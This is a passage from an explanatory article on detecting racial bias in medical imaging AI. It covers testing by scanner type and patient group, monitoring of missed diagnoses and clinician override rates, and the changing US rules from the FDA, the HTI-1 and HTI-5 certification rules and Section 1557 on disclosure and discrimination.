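An explanation would be more valuable here than for the risk score. An audit may show that a model misses disease more often in Black patients, but the cause could be a badly placed threshold, wrong labels, milder disease or reliance on race, and each needs a different remedy. Some people would also object to a model that used race even if its error rates were equal. Results by group cannot show whether a model uses race. A heat map for one patient would help little, because information about race is spread over so much of the chest. To find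 out, researchers would have to change or remove the suspected information in many images and measure the effect on diagnosis.

### Testing in place of an explanation

When no one can explain how a model reaches its answers, tests have to expose the shortcuts it might be using. Testing at a second hospital with similar machines and patients adds little. It is more informative to test the model separately on each make of scanner, on bedside and standing X-rays, and on patients with and without tubes or pacemakers. Averaging these results would hide the failures the tests are meant to find.

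Monitoring after deployment has to include patients whom the model labels healthy. Suppose the model labels 10,000 X-rays as having no finding. If doctors reread a random 500 of them and find disease in ten, the model has probably missed about 200 patients. Checking only the X-rays it flags would reveal false alarms but none of these misses. Hospitals should also repeat the tests when they buy a new scanner or update the software, because either can change the model's results.

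A record of how often doctors overrule a model is also useful. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health regulation, describes one from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether insurance will cover a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Insurance requests are very different from X-rays, and disagreement alone doesn't show who was right. But a hospital could compare how often radiologists overrule an image model for patients of each race, sex and age, then investigate any large differences.

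### What US regulators require

No general federal rule appears to require developers to publish an image model's results by race, sex and age. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. By May 2024 the agency had authorised 882 AI devices, 671 of them for radiology, according to Trafton.

When the FDA created categories for several kinds of image-reading software, it required test data with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each. It gave examples of cohorts defined by confounders, other diseases and image acquisition, but did not explicitly list race. In January 2025, the agency recommended in draft guidance that developers report results for demographic groups, but FDA guidance is not binding.

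More guidance may follow. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate generative AI medical devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Public information about existing devices is often poor. In 2021, Banerjee's team noted that public regulatory documents did not show results for relevant demographic groups. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, cite two later studies that also found gaps in demographic reporting for FDA-authorised tools. Their review included studies of sepsis and mortality prediction even though it was supposed to exclude AI that does not use images, but this inconsistency does not undermine the two studies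 of FDA devices.

Another set of requirements is about to end. Since January 2025, federally certified electronic health record software has had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis warning system. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the tool's intended use, its use of demographic data, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. These rules could cover a risk score built into a hospital's record software, but they might not cover an X-ray model the hospital bought separately.

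The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5 in October 2026 that removes both requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, but it still removes the information requirement for AI.

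Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms fell under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The post objects that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and check such tools. The objection is a good one because those staff need to know how a developer tested a model before they can plan their own tests.

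Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to their use of tools that support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure" these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

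In October 2025, a court struck down provisions on gender identity in the regulation. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those provisions and confirms that the others, including the section on decision tools, remain in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology notes that changing priorities, a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance have made the government's intentions unclear.

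It is also unclear how the duty to identify tools applies to an image model. A formula with a field for the patient's race plainly uses race as an input. An X-ray network receives only pixels, but a model can predict race from them with high accuracy. If "factors that measure" race include features that merely encode it, the duty could cover almost any chest X-ray model. Otherwise, a hospital might have no duty to look for such models, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to its use of them.

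Hospitals therefore remain responsible for discrimination even though some developers no longer have to give them the information they need to check for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and request them again with every model update.
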